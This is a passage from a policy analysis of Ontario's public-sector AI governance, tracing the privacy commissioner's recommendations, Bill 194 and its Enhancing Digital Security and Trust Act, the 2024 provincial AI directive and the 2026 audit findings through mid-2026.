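McMaster agreed to use the federal government's algorithmic assessment tool, and Kosseim asked it to report on all her recommendations within six months.

The commissioner cited research suggesting that such software flags people with darker skin more often, but she could not make findings under human rights law. She also could not establish how Respondus's algorithm worked, because she had no power to investigate a private company. It was unclear whether McMaster had asked Respondus how it worked. The private-sector privacy law that her office had supported in 2021 might have helped her investigate the company, but Ontario had not enacted one.

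The case both supports and complicates her argument for enforcement. McMaster had been fairly careful by ordinary standards, with a pilot project, a privacy assessment and human review of the flags, but it still breached a binding statute. Binding rules are therefore not enough if institutions misunderstand them or expect few consequences. The decision also came more than three years after the complaint, too late to help the students who had sat those exams.

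Lawyers nevertheless found the recommendations useful because there was so little other guidance. Cardy (2024), in *Ontario Privacy Commissioner Outlines Privacy-protective Steps for Use of AI*, wrote that Canadian organizations using AI to process personal information were "working in a vacuum" without definitive standards. She suggested that the commissioner's advice could also help organizations outside Ontario's public sector.

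### Why the position hardened

Generative AI may explain the IPC's change of position. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between Kosseim's mild blog post and the joint statement. The IPC mentioned AI-generated text, images and voices in its annual report, and in the 2024 interview Kosseim described AI as "the most fundamental paradigm shift of our generation".

Generative AI explains the urgency of the call better than the demand for binding rules, which probably had more to do with the framework's slow progress. The IPC had already raised opacity, bias and weak safeguards in 2021, and exam monitoring, its most detailed case, did not involve a chatbot. In 2021 Kosseim had called guidelines an "early step", and two years later the government had produced little beyond drafts. The IPC's request that the province "resume" its leadership is the clearest sign that it thought the work had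 stalled. In the McMaster decision, Kosseim described the joint statement as an appeal to "press forward" and turn the framework into binding rules.

The IPC took longer to ask for a general statute on public-sector AI. It criticized rule-making by regulation as early as September 2021, but proposed detailed statutory wording only after the government introduced Bill 194 in May 2024.

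## Bill 194 and what became of the requests, 2024 to 2026

Todd McCarthy, the minister responsible for government services, introduced Bill 194 on 13 May 2024, a year after the joint statement. Schedule 1 enacts the *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (EDSTA), a new statute on cyber security, AI and children's data. Schedule 2 amends FIPPA to make several privacy changes that Kosseim's office had long wanted, but Schedule 1 gave her very little on AI.

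### How EDSTA treats AI

EDSTA defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers from the input it receives" to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition applies whether an institution buys the system, builds it, hires a contractor to build it or uses a free public tool. It may leave out the simple benefit checker that Kosseim described in 2021, since a program that only applies fixed criteria arguably infers nothing. Cabinet can add other kinds of system by regulation.

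The statute can reach almost the whole public sector. It covers every institution under FIPPA and MFIPPA except the legislature itself, as well as school boards and children's aid societies. However, the main AI duties apply only to bodies that cabinet names in a regulation, and only in circumstances that it specifies. Under section 5, those bodies must:

- tell the public about their use of AI
- develop and follow an accountability framework
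- take whatever steps cabinet sets to manage the risks
- meet any other requirements in the regulations
- avoid any use that the regulations prohibit

Under section 6, cabinet can also require a body to have a person oversee its use of an AI system and answer questions about it. Section 8 lets the minister set technical standards.

A hospital that uses AI to rank patients in its emergency department has no AI duties under EDSTA until cabinet brings it under section 5. To do that, cabinet must name hospitals, describe the uses covered, and specify what a hospital has to disclose and do about the risks. Privacy and human rights law still apply to the hospital in the meantime.

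Enforcement would be weak even with regulations in place, because EDSTA sets no penalties and gives nobody outside the government the power to enforce its AI rules. Under section 13, a breach does not affect the validity of a decision, so a person refused a benefit could not overturn the refusal just because the institution had broken those rules. The act also creates no private duty of care (section 12), which makes it harder to sue for negligence.

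All of these sections came into force on 29 January 2025 under the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025), and the legislature had not amended them by June 2026. However, sections 5 and 6 bind nobody until cabinet names the bodies they apply to.

### What the commissioner wanted in the statute

Kosseim responded on 24 June 2024 with the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Written Submission on Bill 194*. She praised the government for acting but objected that the bill did "not include any of the guardrails" from the 2023 joint statement. She had not insisted on a statute in 2023, but she now wanted the most important rules in the act itself. She warned that the federal government had also left the substance of its AI bill to regulations, then changed its approach after heavy criticism.

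Kosseim's first recommendation was to add a purpose clause, which guides how courts and officials interpret the rest of an act. The bill's preamble already mentioned privacy, transparency and independent oversight, but a preamble has no legal force of its own. Her clause included the principle that someone independent of government should review compliance.

Recommendation 2 asked for a clause acknowledging the IPC's oversight role. The clause would only have confirmed the powers the IPC already had under privacy and access laws, and it would not have let the office act against an unfair system that used no personal information.

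Recommendation 10 was more ambitious. Kosseim wanted the act to require AI systems to follow six principles, with the details left to regulations:

- **Valid and reliable:** systems pass independent testing before use, and institutions keep testing them afterwards.
- **Safe:** institutions monitor systems throughout their life for harmful behaviour.
- **Privacy protective:** institutions have clear legal authority for the personal data they use, including training data, and people can choose a human decision-maker where appropriate.
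- **Transparent:** institutions tell people about AI decisions and keep enough technical information to explain them.
- **Accountable:** institutions assess algorithmic and privacy risks, people can challenge decisions, and an independent body can order corrections.
- **Human rights affirming:** designers try to redress past discrimination as well as avoid repeating it.

Under recommendation 11, the rules would become stricter as the risk rose. For example, a tool that flags families for a child protection visit would need far more scrutiny than one that books meeting rooms.

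In Recommendation 12, Kosseim called for the statute to list banned uses of AI and let cabinet add to the list by regulation. She had not named any such uses in 2021, but now gave four examples from the European Union's AI Act: harmful subliminal manipulation, social scoring that leads to unfair treatment, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality traits.

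In *Standing Committee on Justice Policy of the Legislative Assembly Re Bill 194*, her notes for the committee hearing that November, Kosseim listed recommendations 1, 2, 10 and 12 as her priorities on AI. She left out risk tiers, perhaps because cabinet could easily add them by regulation.

### The case for leaving the details to regulation

Kosseim accepted part of the government's reasoning. In her submission, she called the decision to defer rules "understandable in a rapidly changing environment". She told the committee that technical standards needed room to evolve, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *JP054* (2024), the transcript of the first hearing. At the same hearing, McCarthy said the government had designed the bill to be "as nimble and dynamic as the technology".

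Charles Finlay, who runs a university cyber security centre, agreed that the details were better left to regulations because threats were changing quickly. His remarks, in the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *JP055* (2024), were mainly about the cyber security sections.

Business groups had mixed views. The Ontario Chamber of Commerce feared that "overly prescriptive standards" could hinder innovation, particularly at small and medium-sized companies. It also complained of ambiguous requirements, limited public consultation and a lack of enforcement. TECHNATION, a technology industry group, called for a balance between regulation and innovation and proposed jointly developing standards for fairness and privacy.

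Lawyers were more critical. The Ontario Bar Association warned in its paper *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* that leaving the details to regulations removes the oversight and debate that a bill receives in the legislature. The Law Commission of Ontario told the committee that other jurisdictions had already learned how to regulate public-sector AI, and asked that the act include principles and risk categories.

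The need for flexibility is a good reason to leave testing methods and reporting formats to regulation, but a weaker reason to omit general principles. Those principles should still apply after most changes in technology, and the government had largely endorsed them in its own framework. Prohibitions are a harder case because a badly drafted ban can block useful systems until the legislature amends it.

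### Which amendments passed

The committee voted on the bill on 21 November 2024. Only two amendments passed, both from the government, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *JP057* (2024). One updated the minister's title and the other exempted the legislature from EDSTA. Government members defeated every opposition amendment that reached a vote, including several that copied the IPC's wording.

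Chris Glover of the New Democratic Party, the official opposition, proposed the IPC's oversight clause. Brian Riddell, a government member, replied that further powers would limit the government's flexibility. His colleague Will Bouma suggested that Kosseim run for office if she wanted oversight of the law. Glover pointed out that the clause gave Kosseim no new powers, so these were poor objections.

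Another amendment would have required the minister to develop a governance framework based on the IPC's principles, and to consult the public and the IPC before making regulations. Riddell said the amendment duplicated existing rules. Glover's party had also added requirements that the IPC had not requested, such as storing Ontario data in Ontario and supporting local creators through procurement.

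The government had a better case against the proposed list of prohibitions. The list included the practices Kosseim had named, but its first item was "automated decision making". Read literally, that item would have stopped institutions covered by section 5 from using AI even to approve routine applications automatically. Riddell called the list over-restrictive, and he was right about this item. The deadline for new amendments had passed, so the committee could not remove the item and keep the rest.

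Brian Saunderson, another government member, argued that the act did not need its own human rights principles because Ontario's Human Rights Code already takes precedence over other provincial laws. His argument answers the worry that EDSTA might permit discrimination, but it does not replace the IPC's proposal, which would also have required designers to address past discrimination.

Bill 194 received royal assent on 25 November. Kosseim wrote afterwards that it had "missed the opportunity to secure Ontarians' trust" in AI, according to Law360 Canada's *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings*.

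Kosseim had more success on privacy. Since 1 July 2025, provincial institutions have had to assess privacy risks before collecting personal information and report serious breaches. The IPC can also order them to stop or change their information practices, as the law firm WeirFoulds explained in *Bill 194*. Beamish had asked for such powers in 2019, and in a case like McMaster's, Kosseim could now issue an order instead of a recommendation. But Bill 194 did not make these changes to MFIPPA, so they do not apply to municipalities, police services or school boards.

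### The directive of December 2024

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* took effect on 1 December 2024, less than a week after Bill 194 became law. The Management Board of Cabinet, a committee of ministers, issued it under a separate statute. The directive binds all ministries and provincial agencies, but not hospitals, universities, school boards, municipalities or police services.

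Within the government, it covers AI in policy development as well as in public services, so it includes many of the back-office uses that Kosseim raised in 2021.

A ministry that wants to use AI must first document the problem it is trying to solve and decide whether AI is justified. It must then assess the risks, apply controls in proportion to them, and keep the assessment and controls up to date. Each year it reports its AI uses and their risks to the ministry responsible for the directive, and the two ministries work together to publish a list of uses. If people deal directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, or if AI helps make a decision about them, the ministry must tell them and give them a way to ask about it. Provincial agencies have similar duties.

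The directive creates no new way to challenge a decision. An applicant can learn that AI helped a ministry refuse a benefit, but can appeal only if another law already allows it. The directive includes human oversight among its six principles but does not specify when a person must make the final decision. Ministries must assign a risk level to each use, but the directive does not define the levels or require ministries to publish their assessments. The federal directive covers all three points.

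Deputy ministers and agency heads must ensure that their organizations follow the directive. The responsible ministry promotes compliance and reviews the text at least every two years, so the first review was due by December 2026. Ministers on the Management Board can grant exemptions. The IPC and the OHRC have no role in overseeing compliance, reviewing the directive or granting exemptions.

The first detailed outside evidence came in May 2026 from the auditor general, who is independent of the government. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found serious weaknesses:

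- Only 1,800 of about 55,000 public servants, or 3%, had completed the voluntary training on responsible AI by August 2025.
- Staff had visited 400 AI websites between April and August 2025, and a Microsoft security tool rated 244 of them unsafe.
- The ministry in charge had identified no prohibited uses of AI.
- It had not addressed gaps in a vendor's tests of a facial recognition system for online services, although the test sample was too small and did not represent Ontario's population.

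The auditor also examined how the province's purchasing agency chose AI scribes, which write medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Evaluators had found errors, including invented content, in notes from most of the approved vendors' systems. Five of the 20 approved vendors had not submitted the required privacy and security assessments.

The website figures date from the directive's first year, and the responsible ministry accepted all five recommendations addressed to it. Even so, the audit supports Kosseim's argument for independent oversight, because the auditor cannot order anyone to fix the problems an audit exposes.

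### New principles, but no AI regulation

In January 2026 the IPC and the OHRC published their own principles for public-sector AI. Global News reported that they called the guidance "urgent and pressing" because the government had not finished its AI regulations. Kosseim said the government had only "high-level principles" that applied directly to ministries, and that regulations would clarify the rules for hospitals, schools and other public bodies. Scassa, who had chaired the government's AI working group, wrote that the principles filled a gap left by the province's delay.

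The principles are guidance, so they cannot replace the binding rules that the two bodies had sought since 2023. The Ontario Human Rights Commission compared the principles with the directive, described the two documents as complementary, and said the aim was to give institutions more specific advice. Institutions that the directive does not cover still have some reason to follow the principles, because the IPC may consider similar issues when it investigates a privacy complaint, as it did at McMaster.

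The government made two regulations under EDSTA in March 2026, and both took effect on 1 July. The Government of Ontario's web page *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* summarizes them. The first requires hospitals, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies to assess their cyber security every two years and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The second requires school boards to give written notice when they share a student's personal digital information with an outside software application.

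Neither regulation sets rules for AI. For example, a school board that adopts an AI tutoring program may have to tell parents that the vendor receives their child's data, but it does not have to explain how the program uses AI or test the program for bias.

At a cyber security conference in April, Christopher Parsons, the IPC's director of research and technology, called EDSTA "no more than an empty shell", as Urosevic (2026) reported in *Ontario’s AI Law is an ‘empty shell’, privacy watchdog warns*. This was a fair description of the AI sections but too harsh for the statute as a whole, since the cyber security rules were about to take effect. The main practical value of the AI sections is that cabinet can now impose AI rules without a new bill.

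There was little sign of progress that summer. On its AI policy web page, *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario*, the Government of Ontario was still promising in August to consult further on "potential requirements for the broader public sector", meaning publicly funded bodies such as hospitals and universities. The OECD policy database's 9 September entry, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), lists a definition of AI and powers to make regulations, but no AI regulation. That month, Canada's privacy regulators issued a joint resolution on AI in health care, also non-binding.

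The table compares Kosseim's main requests from 2021 with the rules in September 2026.

| Request in 2021 | Directive | EDSTA and its regulations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the systems covered | Defines an AI system | Uses nearly the same definition | **Met**, though simple rule-based programs may fall outside |
| Name the institutions covered and consider back-office uses | Covers ministries and provincial agencies, including internal uses | Could cover most public bodies, but cabinet has named none for AI | **Partly met:** no AI-specific rules bind hospitals, municipalities or police |
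| Disclose each system's purpose, data and results | Requires notice to the public and a list of uses | Power unused | **Partly met:** ministries need not publish the data used or evidence that a system works |
| Make institutions accountable | Assigns responsibilities and requires annual reports | Power unused | **Partly met:** the duties stop at ministries and agencies |
| Define which risk assessments apply and when | Requires risk assessments and updates | Power unused | **Partly met:** the directive sets no common risk levels or specific triggers for reassessment |
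| Set criteria and provide support for human oversight | States a general principle | Power unused | **Unmet:** no rule specifies when a person must intervene |
| Consider banning uses that could seriously harm human rights | Contains no list of banned uses | Allows bans, but cabinet has made none | **Unmet:** the government has identified no prohibited uses |
| Establish strong, independent oversight | Relies on internal checks | Names no independent overseer | **Unmet:** the IPC's new FIPPA powers cover personal information, not AI in general |
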